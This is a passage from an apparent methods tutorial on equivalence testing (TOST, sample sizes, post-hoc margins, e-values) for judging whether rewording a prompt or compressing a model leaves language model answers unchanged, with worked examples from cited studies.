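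Comparing only the most common answers removes much of this noise, but the result then depends heavily on how close the model was to a tie. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested five models on French questions before and after edits to the text. For each model, the study sorted the questions originally answered correctly by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. The quarter with the smallest gaps accounted for between 63 and 97 percent of the switches from right to wrong, depending on the model and how heavy the edits were.

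The most common answer is also hard to measure when two answers are nearly tied. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models chose between pairs of responses to ten questions, 20 times per question under each of two prompts with the same intended meaning. One prompt began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked the model to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and gave it steps to follow. The response GPT-4o-mini chose most often was the same under both prompts for eight of the ten questions, and for GPT-4.1-mini it was the same for seven. Some of the reversals could be chance. If a model has a 55 percent chance of choosing one response under either prompt, two batches of 20 will have opposite majorities nearly three times in ten.

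### Percentage points or log-odds

A move from 50 to 55 percent and a move from 1 to 6 percent are both 5 points. But the first makes an answer slightly more common, while the second makes it six times as common. The log-odds scale captures this difference. The log-odds of a probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below it. On this scale the move from 50 to 55 percent is about 0.20 and the move from 1 to 6 percent is about 1.84.

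The choice of scale can even reverse the direction of the average change. Suppose rewording raises the yes rate on one question from 50 to 60 percent and lowers it on another from 6 to 1 percent. The average yes rate rises by 2.5 points, while the average log-odds fall by about 0.72.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B whether the person in each of 4,472 short biographies was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gendered words to make the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, but it flipped the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase of similar length did. Half a log-odds unit takes a probability of 50 percent down to 38 percent, but takes 99 percent down only to 98.4 percent, and most of this model's answers were far more certain than 99 percent. Changing a person's gender is not a rewording,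 but the same arithmetic applies to rewordings. The model would pass an equivalence test with a margin of a few percentage points and fail one with a margin of 0.2 log-odds.

Percentage points suit claims about how many answers would change, which is what most readers understand by "unchanged". Log-odds, or the plain ratio of the two probabilities, suit rare behaviors. If a model gives dangerous advice 0.01 percent of the time under one wording and 0.06 percent under another, almost any margin in points would allow the 0.05-point shift, but a product with millions of users would produce six times as many dangerous answers. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 100 percent, so a researcher who gets 20 yeses out of 20 can't compute them without some adjustment.

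When a question has more than two possible answers, the change in one answer's probability doesn't capture the full difference. Yang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two full sets of answer probabilities and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the probability of "yes" on a yes/no question drops from 95 to 85 percent, the divergence is about 0.02. Such measures detect changes that leave the top answer the same, but they don't show which answers became more likely, and a value like 0.02 is hard to interpret in practice.

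### What is random at temperature 0

If a model at temperature 0 were perfectly reproducible, every answer probability would be 0 or 100 percent, so every shift would be 0 or 100 points. The average absolute shift, the share of questions over the margin, the share whose most common answer changes and the average disagreement rate would then all equal the proportion of questions that get a different answer. Only the average signed shift could differ, because opposite changes could cancel in it.

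Real systems don't quite behave like this. According to *M-GATE*, the variation left at temperature 0 occurs on the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability, but an early switch between them can change the rest of the response. This affects reasoning models most, because they write so much before answering, and some of them don't accept a temperature of 0. The text of a reply also varies more than the answer. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct texts in about 24 percent of identical runs at temperature 0, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9 percent, though many of those texts could contain the same answer.

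A researcher can run identical prompts twice to measure how often a model's answer changes without any rewording. Young and Matthews (2026) did this in *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of gender bias in which five models read short descriptions of emergency patients and assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 to 5, at temperature 0. As a control, they sent 500 of the descriptions to Gemini-3-Flash twice. Of the 499 pairs with valid answers, two had different levels, a rate of 0.4 percent with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 1.4 percent. In the main study, swapping the patient's gender and first name changed the same model's answer in 11.7 percent of cases, far more than this noise would produce.

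The control covered only one of the five models, and it ran on a different hosting service from the main Gemini experiment. This matters most for Nemotron-3-Super, which changed its answer in 43.8 percent of cases after the swap, even though the shares of women and men it rated as urgent differed by only 0.7 points. Much of that 43.8 percent may be variation between runs, despite the temperature setting, although it looks like an extreme case of cancellation. In another version, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both descriptions and made the pronouns neutral. If the removal was complete, the two prompts in each pair were identical. Gemini-3-Flash gave different answers to 0.5 percent of these pairs, much as in the control, but Nemotron-3-Super did so for 63.5 percent.

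DeepSeek-V3.1's answers depended on gender, but the overall rate of change did not reveal this because it ignores the direction of each change. The answers changed in 12.0 percent of pairs after the gender swap and in 11.9 percent with the identifying details removed. After the swap, however, changes that rated the woman as less urgent were 2.15 times as common as changes that rated the man as less urgent. With the details removed, the ratio was 1.00.

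When variation between runs is negligible, the remaining uncertainty is how far the result applies to other questions and wordings. Suppose a model at temperature 0 answers 200 questions in two wordings, and 10 answers change. The rate for those questions and wordings is simply 5 percent. If the 200 are a random sample from a larger set, the 95 percent interval for the whole set's rate is about 3 to 9 percent.

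### When token probabilities can replace sampling

Token probabilities can replace sampling only if the provider exposes them and the model answers without reasoning first. The researcher also has to add up the probabilities of each answer's variants, since "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, and use the probabilities at the temperature the claim is about. Yang and colleagues note that next-token probabilities are not meaningful for open-ended text and are not available for models such as Claude.

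Even the probabilities vary a little between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared repeated runs on different chips and with different batch sizes, and found that this variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A few repeated readings will show how large the variation is for a given question.

Apart from that variation, reading the probabilities directly gives the exact shift between two given wordings of one question, so no test is needed. If the probabilities are 70.3 and 66.1 percent, the shift is 4.2 points, and the researcher only has to compare it with the margin. Equivalence tests are for shifts that the researcher has to estimate from a sample of answers, questions or wordings.

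### Two wordings, a population of wordings, or the worst one

The claim that rewording leaves the answer unchanged can be about two particular wordings, the average over a population of rewordings, or every rewording, including the one that changes the answer most. Evidence for the first is often weak evidence for the others.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a version of this mistake, now called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) explains it as treating the particular words or sentences in an experiment as fixed, which makes a quirk of the chosen materials look like a general fact about language. The remedy is to treat them as a random sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions and prompt variants as random in its statistical model,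 so that its conclusions apply to all those that might have been drawn. It treats the language model and the temperature as fixed, because researchers usually choose those on purpose.

Collecting more answers to the same wordings does not solve the problem. Suppose the answer probability is 70 percent on average but varies between rewordings with a standard deviation, σ, of 6 points. If a researcher samples W rewordings and collects n answers to each, the standard error of the estimated average is approximately

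√(σ²/W + p(1 − p)/(Wn)).

Splitting 5,000 answers evenly between two rewordings gives a standard error of about 4.3 points, while splitting them among 50 gives about 1.1 points. But with only one answer to each wording, the researcher could not separate the effect of wording from sampling noise, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out.

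The researcher also has to say which population the rewordings come from, because different populations give different averages. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage their condition at home. Its answers changed in about 6 percent of cases when a paraphrase altered 5 percent of the tokens, and in about 14 percent when it altered 60 percent. Results also varied with the kind of paraphrase in the BBQ experiments by Chataigner and colleagues. Formal paraphrases raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ambiguous questions by about 9 percent relative to the original, while the average rise across all five kinds was 1.35 percent.

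A claim about the worst wording is much stronger. Faghih and colleagues come closest to it by counting a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. Accuracy by this standard was consistently lower than on the original wording. They also counted a question as correct if the model answered at least one version correctly, which for some models gave an accuracy about 30 percentage points higher than on the original wording. Testing more rewordings can only lower the first figure and raise the second, so both depend on how many versions a study includes.

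The worst wording is also hard to find. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) cites earlier work in which neither the model's own preferences nor the predictability of the text could identify it. In its own experiments, the worst wording tended to lie relatively far from the original in the model's internal representation. Light edits are therefore the least likely to expose a problem, but heavier rewordings are more likely to change the meaning, in which case a different answer may be correct.

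Testing a sample of rewordings can only put an upper bound on the share that change the answer. If a researcher draws 50 at random, measures each shift precisely and finds that none exceeds the margin, then at 95 percent confidence fewer than about 6 percent of the rewordings in that population exceed it. If users phrase the question in thousands of ways, hundreds of those wordings could still change the answer.

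## Two one-sided tests for one question in two wordings

The simplest use of an equivalence test is to compare two given wordings of a single question. The researcher collects the same number of answers to each wording and wants to show that the true shift is smaller than a margin, m, fixed before collecting any data. Schuirmann proposed two one-sided tests (TOST) for this purpose, to replace the power approach.

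### The two starting hypotheses

If δ is the true shift, the starting hypothesis of an equivalence test is

δ ≤ −m or δ ≥ m,

and rejecting it leaves −m < δ < m.

Schuirmann's procedure splits this hypothesis in two and tests each half with an ordinary one-sided test. The null hypothesis is δ ≤ −m for the lower test and δ ≥ m for the upper test. If both tests reject, we conclude that the shift lies between −m and m.

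Each test measures how far the estimate is from one edge of the margin, in standard errors. If d is the measured shift and SE its standard error, the two statistics are

z(lower) = (d + m)/SE and z(upper) = (m − d)/SE.

A test rejects its hypothesis at the 5 percent level if its statistic is at least 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 percent of the time. For small drug trials, Schuirmann took the cut-off from the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the variance. With hundreds of yes-or-no answers, the normal cut-off is close enough unless the answer probabilities are near 0 or 100 percent.

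The standard error is

SE = √(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n),

where p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the measured proportions and n is the number of answers per wording. Difference tests often pool the two batches into a single proportion, because they assume that the two probabilities are equal. TOST assumes that they differ, so the proportions stay separate.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers yes to the road-charge question 288 times out of 400 and yes to the rewording 280 times out of 400. The proportions are 72 and 70 percent, so the measured shift is 2 percentage points. The standard error of the shift is √(0.72 × 0.28/400 + 0.70 × 0.30/400), or about 3.2 percentage points.

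| | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Lower test | z = 3.74, p = 0.0001 | z = 2.18, p = 0.015 |
| Upper test | z = 2.49, p = 0.006 | z = 0.94, p = 0.175 |
| Reported p-value | 0.006 | 0.175 |
| Verdict | Equivalent | Equivalence not shown |

With a margin of 10 points, both tests reject and the researcher can claim equivalence. With a margin of 5 points, the lower test still rejects, so the researcher can rule out that the rewording raised the yes rate by 5 points or more. But the upper test does not reject, so the rewording may have lowered the yes rate by 5 points or more.

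A difference test on the same data gives a p-value of about 0.53 whatever the margin, because the margin plays no part in it.

### Why each test runs at 5 percent

Researchers need a Bonferroni or similar correction when any single rejection is enough for a claim, but not for TOST, because they can claim equivalence only if both tests reject.

Suppose the margin is 10 points and the true shift is exactly +10. The researcher will wrongly claim equivalence only if the upper test rejects, which happens 5 percent of the time. The lower test will almost certainly reject too, but correctly, since the shift is above −10. If the true shift is −10, the roles are reversed. The shift cannot be both +10 and −10, so the two 5 percent risks do not add up to 10 percent.

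Schuirmann calculated that the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence never exceeds the level set for the one-sided tests. It comes very close to that level once the range from −m to +m is five or six standard errors wide. In the example, a margin of 10 points makes this range about six standard errors wide.

The reported p-value is the larger of the two one-sided p-values. A p-value is the smallest significance level at which a test would reject, and equivalence requires both tests to reject. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, applies this to a failed replication of a study in which people judged moral wrongs more harshly after seeing organic food. The replication had 184 participants and found a difference of 0.03 on a seven-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.384. The one-sided p-values were 0.001 and 0.004, so the p-value to report is 0.004.

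Other ways of combining the two tests can declare equivalence without good evidence. The statisticians Hauck and Anderson had proposed a procedure whose p-value is the absolute difference between the one-sided p-values. Schuirmann pointed out that one-sided p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 would give 0.04, so the procedure would declare equivalence even though the study was far from ruling out a large difference in either direction. In a study of wording, these p-values could come from a measured shift of half a point, with a margin of 2 points and a standard error of 10.

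### The 90 percent interval

TOST is the same as checking whether a confidence interval lies inside the margin. The lower test rejects when (d + m)/SE is at least 1.645, which rearranges to

d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −m.

The upper test rejects when

d + 1.645 × SE ≤ m.

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90 percent confidence interval for the shift. So with TOST at the 5 percent level, we declare equivalence exactly when that interval fits between −m and +m. In the example, the interval is 2 ± 5.3, or about −3.3 to 7.3 points, so we declare equivalence with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5.

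Requiring the 90 percent interval to fit inside the margin limits the rate of false equivalence claims to 5 percent. The interval misses the true value 10 percent of the time, with half of the misses on each side. If the true shift is +10, only an interval entirely below +10 can lead to a false claim, and this happens 5 percent of the time. Requiring the 95 percent interval to fit inside the margin is a legitimate but stricter choice, which means running each one-sided test at 2.5 percent. Here the 95 percent interval runs from −4.3 to 8.3.

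### Combining a difference test with an equivalence test

A researcher can run a difference test and an equivalence test on the same data, and Lakens describes four possible outcomes. The table gives an example of each, with a margin of 5 points. The difference test is significant when the 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero, and the equivalence test passes when the 90 percent confidence interval fits inside ±5 points.

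| Yes answers | Shift | 90% interval | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 and 2,070 of 3,000 | 1 point | −1.0 to 3.0 | −1.3 to 3.3 | Equivalent, no difference detected |
| 7,000 and 6,800 of 10,000 | 2 points | 0.9 to 3.1 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Different but equivalent |
| 300 and 260 of 400 | 10 points | 4.7 to 15.3 | 3.7 to 16.3 | Different, equivalence not shown |
| 288 and 280 of 400 | 2 points | −3.3 to 7.3 | −4.3 to 8.3 | Undecided |

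A result of "different but equivalent" means that the rewording changes the yes rate, but by less than the researcher decided would matter. The study with 10,000 answers per wording fails the power approach but passes TOST.

An undecided result means the study was too small to rule out either a zero shift or a shift as large as the margin. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, shows how such a result can change with more data. In a made-up study of whether carrying heavy boxes affects mood, the measured difference is −0.32 on a rating scale and the margin is 0.5. With 15 people per group, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35 and the result is undecided. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142. The study then shows both a difference and equivalence, though the p-value for equivalence is only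 just significant at 0.048.

In the table's third study, the 90 percent interval starts at 4.7, so the true shift could still be slightly under the 5-point margin. To claim that the rewording changes the answers by more than the margin, the whole interval must lie beyond it. The chapter calls this a minimum effect test. With 1,600 answers per wording and the same yes rates, the interval would run from 7.4 to 12.6, which would support the claim.

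The chapter also advises against describing a passed equivalence test as showing "no effect", because passing rules out only shifts larger than the margin. The sentence that reports equivalence should also state the margin, because "the two wordings are equivalent" is uninformative unless the reader knows whether the margin was 2 points or 20.

### How many answers the test needs

If the two wordings have the same answer probability, p, the measured shift varies around zero with a standard error (SE) of √(2p(1 − p)/n). The test passes if the measured shift is within m − 1.645 × SE of zero.

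For 80 percent power, the measured shift must land inside that range 80 percent of the time. It can miss on either side, so the remaining 20 percent splits into 10 percent above and 10 percent below. A normal variable exceeds 1.282 standard errors 10 percent of the time, which gives

m − 1.645 × SE = 1.282 × SE.

So m has to equal 2.927 standard errors. Putting in the formula for the standard error and solving for n gives

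n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)²/m².

This is the formula in Lakens's primer, adapted to yes-or-no answers. The table gives the number of answers per wording when p is 70 percent, and the number below which the test cannot pass even if both measured proportions are exactly 70 percent.

| Margin | Cannot pass below | 80 percent power | 90 percent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 114 | 360 | 455 |
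| 5 points | 455 | 1,440 | 1,820 |
| 2 points | 2,840 | 9,000 | 11,370 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed. That number also depends on p. With a 5-point margin and 80 percent power, each wording needs about 1,710 answers at p = 50 percent and about 620 at p = 90 percent. A researcher who doesn't know p in advance can plan for 50 percent, which requires the most answers.

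With 400 answers per wording and p at 70 percent, the standard error is 3.24 points, and 1.645 times that is 5.3. Even if the model gave exactly 280 yeses to each wording, the 90 percent interval would run from −5.3 to 5.3, and the study would fail to show equivalence within a 5-point margin. It could pass if both measured proportions came out above 75 percent by chance, because the standard error is slightly smaller there, but this would almost never happen with a true probability of 70 percent. A researcher can therefore know before starting that a study of this size will almost certainly not show equivalence.

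Schuirmann's drug example has the same property. With limits of ±20 units and 10 degrees of freedom, the test cannot show equivalence if the standard error is above 11.04, even if the measured difference is zero.

The formula assumes a true shift of exactly zero, which is rare for a rewording. If the true probabilities are 70 and 68 percent, showing equivalence within 5 points with 80 percent power takes about 2,900 answers per wording, twice as many as the formula gives. The required number grows without limit as the true shift approaches the margin. With 400 answers per wording and a 10-point margin, the test shows equivalence about 85 percent of the time if the true shift is zero, but slightly less than half the time if it is 5 points.

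### When nearly every answer is the same

The standard error formula is unreliable when the rate of yes answers is near 0 or 100 percent, and can produce false claims of equivalence. If a model answers yes 20 times out of 20 to both wordings, the 90 percent interval shrinks to a single point and TOST passes with any margin, however small.

Ferrara (2026) ran into this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested whether language models can tell that someone has altered their internal computation. To check the measuring procedure, Ferrara trained one model to report such alterations, and it was right on all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones. The bootstrap interval, which comes from repeatedly resampling the data, had zero width because the results did not vary. Ferrara notes that the error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

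The problem also arises when the counts are not perfect. Suppose the model answers yes to one wording 100 percent of the time and to the other 90 percent of the time, the margin is 10 points, and the researcher collects 50 answers to each. The true shift equals the margin, so the test should pass at most 5 percent of the time. With the usual standard error, it passes whenever the second wording gets at least 48 yeses, which happens 11 percent of the time.

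A score test avoids this by computing the standard error under the hypothesis it is testing. It finds the best-fitting pair of probabilities exactly 10 points apart and uses that pair's standard error instead of the one from the measured proportions. In this example, that pair is 100 and 90 percent, with a standard error of 4.2 points. The test then passes only if the second wording gets at least 49 yeses, which happens about 3 percent of the time. For a model that answers yes 20 times out of 20 to both wordings, the score method gives an interval of about ±12 points instead of one with zero width.

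Exact tests calculate the probability of every possible pair of counts from the binomial distribution instead of using a normal approximation, then find the highest false-pass rate among all pairs of probabilities that are m apart. This keeps the false-pass rate at or below 5 percent with any sample size, but the actual rate is usually below 5 percent, so exact tests need somewhat more answers. Either method is better than the standard formula when a batch contains only a few yeses or a few noes.

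### The cost of caution in small studies

TOST is very conservative when there is little data. Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997) showed in *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem* that it is biased, meaning that in some cases of true equivalence it passes less often than its significance level. As the noise grows, its chance of passing falls to zero even when the true difference is zero. The study with 400 answers and a 5-point margin is one such case.

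Brown and colleagues built a test that avoids this bias and is always at least as likely as TOST to detect equivalence, with the same 5 percent limit on false claims. In one calculation with a standard error of 0.55 times the margin, it had almost twice the power of TOST when the true difference was zero. The gain became negligible when the standard error was below 0.4 times the margin or the maximum power was above 80 percent. A study that meets the sample-size formula has a standard error of 0.34 times the margin, so this more complicated test would add almost no power.

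The extra power may also be undesirable in a small study. The new test can declare equivalence however noisy the data are, and when the noise is large enough it can do so even if the measured difference is outside the margin. Schuirmann had objected to the same feature in Hauck and Anderson's procedure, arguing that an inadequate study should have no chance of showing equivalence. Brown and colleagues found no fundamental reason to forbid it, but they offered modified versions of the test for researchers who dislike it.

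For the road-charge question, such a pass would be weak evidence of equivalence. With 400 answers per wording, a 5-point margin and a known standard error of 3.24 points, the most powerful test at the 5 percent level would declare equivalence if the measured shift were less than about two-thirds of a point. It would pass about 16 percent of the time if the true shift were zero and 5 percent of the time if the true shift were at the margin, so a pass would be only about three times as likely with no shift as with a 5-point shift. More answers are usually easy to collect from a language model, so it makes more sense to use TOST with a larger sample.

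### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

Instead of fixing a margin and reporting whether the data pass, a researcher can report the smallest margin at which they would pass. This is the end of the 90 percent interval that is farther from zero, or

|d| + 1.645 × SE.

For the road-charge data, it is 7.3 points.

Ferrara reported results this way for an experiment in which researchers altered the internal computation of language models on some trials and asked the models on every trial whether anything had changed. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model's report ranks a randomly chosen altered trial above an unaltered one, where 50 percent means guessing. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was about 50.07 percent. The smallest margin the data supported was 0.11 percentage points at the 5 percent level, 0.125 at the 1 percent level and 0.15 at the 0.01 percent level.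 The data did not support a margin of 0.10 (p = 0.081).

Ferrara argues that an advantage this small would be useless for monitoring a model, and the argument is convincing whatever margin one would have chosen. But the 11,216 pairs behind the bound came from only two of the eight models tested, and the battery covering all eight had just 508 usable pairs. The bound also covers only sampling noise, not the effect of dropping pairs with unreadable answers, as Ferrara did. Counting those answers as reports of no change instead moved d′, another measure of the models' accuracy, from +0.0039 to −0.1217, a shift about 32 times the size of the original estimate. If AUROC moved in proportion, it would be about 2 points from 50 percent, far outside the 0.11-point margin.

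The smallest supported margin is a valid confidence bound. If researchers repeatedly calculated it at a level fixed in advance, the true size of the shift would be below it in at least 95 percent of studies. Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that it should replace the fixed-margin test, because researchers can rarely justify a single margin and readers have different tolerances. For example, the road-charge result is enough for a reader who can accept an 8-point shift, but not for one who can accept only 5 points. With a fixed margin of 10 points, both would learn only that the study passed. They accept that a fixed margin is enough if the consequences depend only on whether the shift is above or below that value.

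The bound is no longer a test, however. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) point out in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that the data will always pass if a researcher sets the margin just beyond the end of the interval. A model that says yes 14 times out of 20 to one wording and 10 times out of 20 to the other would pass as equivalent with a margin of 45 percentage points. The 5 percent limit on false claims of equivalence no longer applies, because the researcher would claim equivalence whatever the data showed. All the information is in the size of the margin, so reporting that the wordings passed an equivalence test without stressing that size is misleading.

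Campbell and Gustafson also cite an argument by the statistician Ng about replication. Suppose a second researcher repeats the study with the same number of answers and declares in advance the smallest margin at which the first study would have passed. If the standard errors are similar, the second study passes only if its measured shift is closer to zero than the first one's, which happens half the time because the studies are alike. A pass at 7.3 points is therefore much less likely to be repeated than a pass at a declared 10-point margin.

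A margin can be chosen after the study as long as it does not depend on the data. Campbell and Gustafson describe a trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza for which no margin had been declared for showing that the drug was not worse than its comparator. The US drug regulator applied its usual margin for insulins, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in a measure of blood sugar, which the trial's result had not influenced. It accepted the claim because the upper end of the 95 percent interval was 0.3.

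Choosing the significance level after seeing the data causes a similar problem. Each of Ferrara's three pairs of margin and level is valid for a reader who fixed that level beforehand, but the guarantee does not cover a reader who looks through all three and quotes the most attractive one.

Koobs and Koning solve this with e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the starting hypothesis is true. Reaching 20 corresponds to rejection at the 5 percent level, since 20 is 1/0.05. One simple e-value for equivalence compares how probable the measured shift is if the true shift is zero with how probable it is if the true shift is at the nearer edge of the margin. For a normally distributed estimate this is

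exp((m² − 2m|d|)/(2 × SE²)).

For the road-charge data, the e-value is about 18 at a margin of 10 points and reaches 20, the threshold for the 5 percent level, at 10.1 points. The smallest margin that shows equivalence at that level therefore rises from 7.3 to 10.1 points, or to about 9.2 with a more efficient e-value. In exchange, the researcher can see the margins for every level before choosing which level to report. However the researcher chooses, the true error rate divided by the reported level averages at most 1.

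A researcher who has a defensible margin can avoid most of these problems by declaring it before collecting the data, then running TOST and publishing the 90 percent confidence interval with the result. Readers who prefer a different margin can then compare the interval with it.

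## Testing many questions, wordings and answer options

Most studies of rewording cover more than one question. Suppose a researcher has 200 yes-or-no questions, each in an original wording and a rewording, and collects 20 answers to each of the 400 prompts. TOST works much as it does for a single question, but the standard error is different, and the researcher has to decide whether the claim is about the average question or every question.

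### The average shift

The simplest approach treats each question as one observation:

1. For each question, subtract the yes rate under the rewording from the yes rate under the original. This gives 200 measured shifts.
2. Average them.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the 200 shifts by √200 to get the standard error of the average.
4. Claim equivalence if the average plus or minus 1.645 standard errors lies between −m and m.

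Each measured shift is the question's true shift plus the noise that comes from having only 20 answers per wording. The variance of the average is therefore

(V + S)/N,

where N is the number of questions, V is the variance of the true shifts across questions, and S is the mean sampling variance. With n answers per wording, a question's sampling variance is (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n. The standard deviation in step 3 already reflects both V and S, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate them separately. Miller uses the same decomposition to compare two models on one benchmark.

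Pooling the answers, so that the single-question formula compares 4,000 answers to original wordings with 4,000 answers to rewordings, introduces two errors into the standard error. Pooling ignores V, because it treats 20 answers to one question as if they came from 20 different questions, and this makes the standard error too small. It also counts the differences between questions as noise, although they cancel when the researcher compares each question with its own rewording, and this makes the standard error too large. The net result is too small if n × V is larger than the variance of the answer probabilities across questions under the original wordings plus the same variance under the rewordings. Otherwise it is too large.

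The table shows both errors for 200 questions, assuming that the answer probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent under each wording and that the true shifts average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Answers per wording, per question | Correct standard error | Pooled standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.14 points | 5.00 points |
| 10 | 1.47 points | 1.58 points |
| 50 | 0.91 points | 0.71 points |
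| 1,000 | 0.72 points | 0.16 points |

With 1,000 answers per wording, pooling makes the study look more than four times as precise as it is. If the margin and the true average shift in the wider population of questions were both 1 point, a pooled TOST would wrongly claim equivalence about 35 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Collecting more answers reduces S but not V, so the correct standard error never falls below 0.71 points in this example. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about comparing models with repeated answers to each prompt. A bootstrap estimate of the standard error should resample whole questions, each with all its answers to both wordings, because otherwise it loses the benefit of pairing.

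The number of questions needed for 80 percent power, when the true average shift is zero, is

N = (V + S)(1.645 + 1.282)²/m².

A 2-point margin in the same example requires about 7,350 questions with one answer per wording, 570 with 20 answers, and 215 with an unlimited number. Asking each question once per wording takes the fewest answers in total. But someone has to write every rewording and check that it keeps the meaning, so asking fewer questions many times is usually cheaper.

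Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these two sources of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models took the same test, the noise from sampling answers was usually larger than the noise from sampling questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half that due to answers, so averaging over repeated answers made comparisons much more precise. These results may not hold when comparing two wordings given to one model, but a small pilot study would show which source is larger.

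### Which questions the claim covers

The formula above treats the 200 questions as a random sample from a larger population. If the claim is only about those 200, V drops out and the variance of the average is S/N. With 50 answers per wording, the standard error in the example falls from 0.91 to 0.58 points. Wang accepts this narrower analysis when the specific questions matter in themselves, as with a driving test whose questions are public. Most researchers want to generalize to questions they did not ask, so they need to include V.

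If the 200 questions consist of 40 topics with five questions each, and rewording tends to shift all five in the same direction, the study contains fewer than 200 independent observations. Clustering the standard error by topic corrects for this. The researcher subtracts the overall average from each measured shift, adds up the results within each topic, squares each topic's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by N. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. The effect on shifts could be smaller, because some of what makes a passage hard is the same under both wordings.

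### A worked case from compressed models

The most detailed use of paired equivalence testing on language models concerns compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Developers often describe the loss from compression as "negligible", and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined the evidence for such descriptions. The same statistics apply to rewording, because in both cases researchers compare two sets of answers to the same questions and hope to find them alike.

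Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of questions that switched between right and wrong was 12 percent. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, yet in 128 of these the models got different questions right. On a set of 198 questions, one compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others, so its accuracy was unchanged although a third of its results had switched.

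Singh also compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 school mathematics problems. On average over five runs, the model solved 9.12 percent of the problems only under GPTQ and 8.54 percent only under AWQ. Accuracy therefore differed by 0.58 percentage points, although the compression method changed whether the answer was correct on 17.66 percent of the problems.

With one answer per question, each difference in correctness is +1, −1 or 0. If the true average difference is zero, the variance of these differences is the share of questions whose results differ. That share is 0.1766 here, so the standard error for a single run of each method on 1,000 questions is √(0.1766/1,000), or 1.33 points. Multiplying this by 1.645 gives 2.2 points, so a study this size could not show equivalence within 2 points even if the two methods tied exactly.

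The number of questions needed therefore depends on how often results switch, not directly on how hard the questions are. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder than the general knowledge test MMLU, but by Singh's calculation it needs only about a third as many questions because fewer of its results switch. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, instead of pairing them by question, would raise the required number by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7 depending on the benchmark, and 4.2 overall. A researcher studying rewording shouldn't expect pairing to reduce the number as much when sampling single answers at temperature 1, since chance alone makes many of them switch. If every question had the same answer probability, pairing wouldn't reduce the number at all.

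Most of the public comparisons were inconclusive at a 2-point margin. Among the 1,398 that involved older, community-made compressions, 4.9 percent passed an equivalence test, 26.5 percent showed a significant difference, and 69 percent did neither. Among the 309 that involved newer compressions from a single vendor, 17.2 percent passed, 6.1 percent showed a significant difference, and 78 percent were inconclusive.

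Singh then audited published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. Of 17 claims, 16 met the inclusion rules that Singh had registered in advance. None of the 16 had a margin stated beforehand. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result instead of a tolerance. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim, so outsiders could not run a paired test. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and some are probably true.

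Changing the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's replies raised its score on the mathematics problems from 23.2 to 56.6 percent, although the replies were identical. A rewording that changes the format of the replies could also cause a large shift in the score, even if the final answers stayed the same.

### A correction to Singh's sample sizes

Singh's formula for the number of questions is

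n = p_d × (1.645 + 0.842)²/m²,

where p_d is the share of questions whose results differ. Singh says this gives 80 percent power when the true difference is zero, but the correct figure is 60 percent.

The single-question formula uses 1.282 where Singh uses 0.842, because the test can fail on either side of zero. At Singh's sample size, the margin is 2.487 standard errors. The test passes if the measured difference is within 2.487 − 1.645 = 0.842 standard errors of zero, which happens 60 percent of the time when the true difference is zero. Singh's appendix explains why 1.645 is the right one-sided value but gives no reason for 0.842. That value would be correct if the study only had to show that compression does not lower accuracy by more than the margin.

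Using 1.282 raises every count by about 39 percent. The table gives the number of questions needed for a 2-point margin at each benchmark's typical switching rate.

| Benchmark | Results that switch | Singh's count | Count for 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
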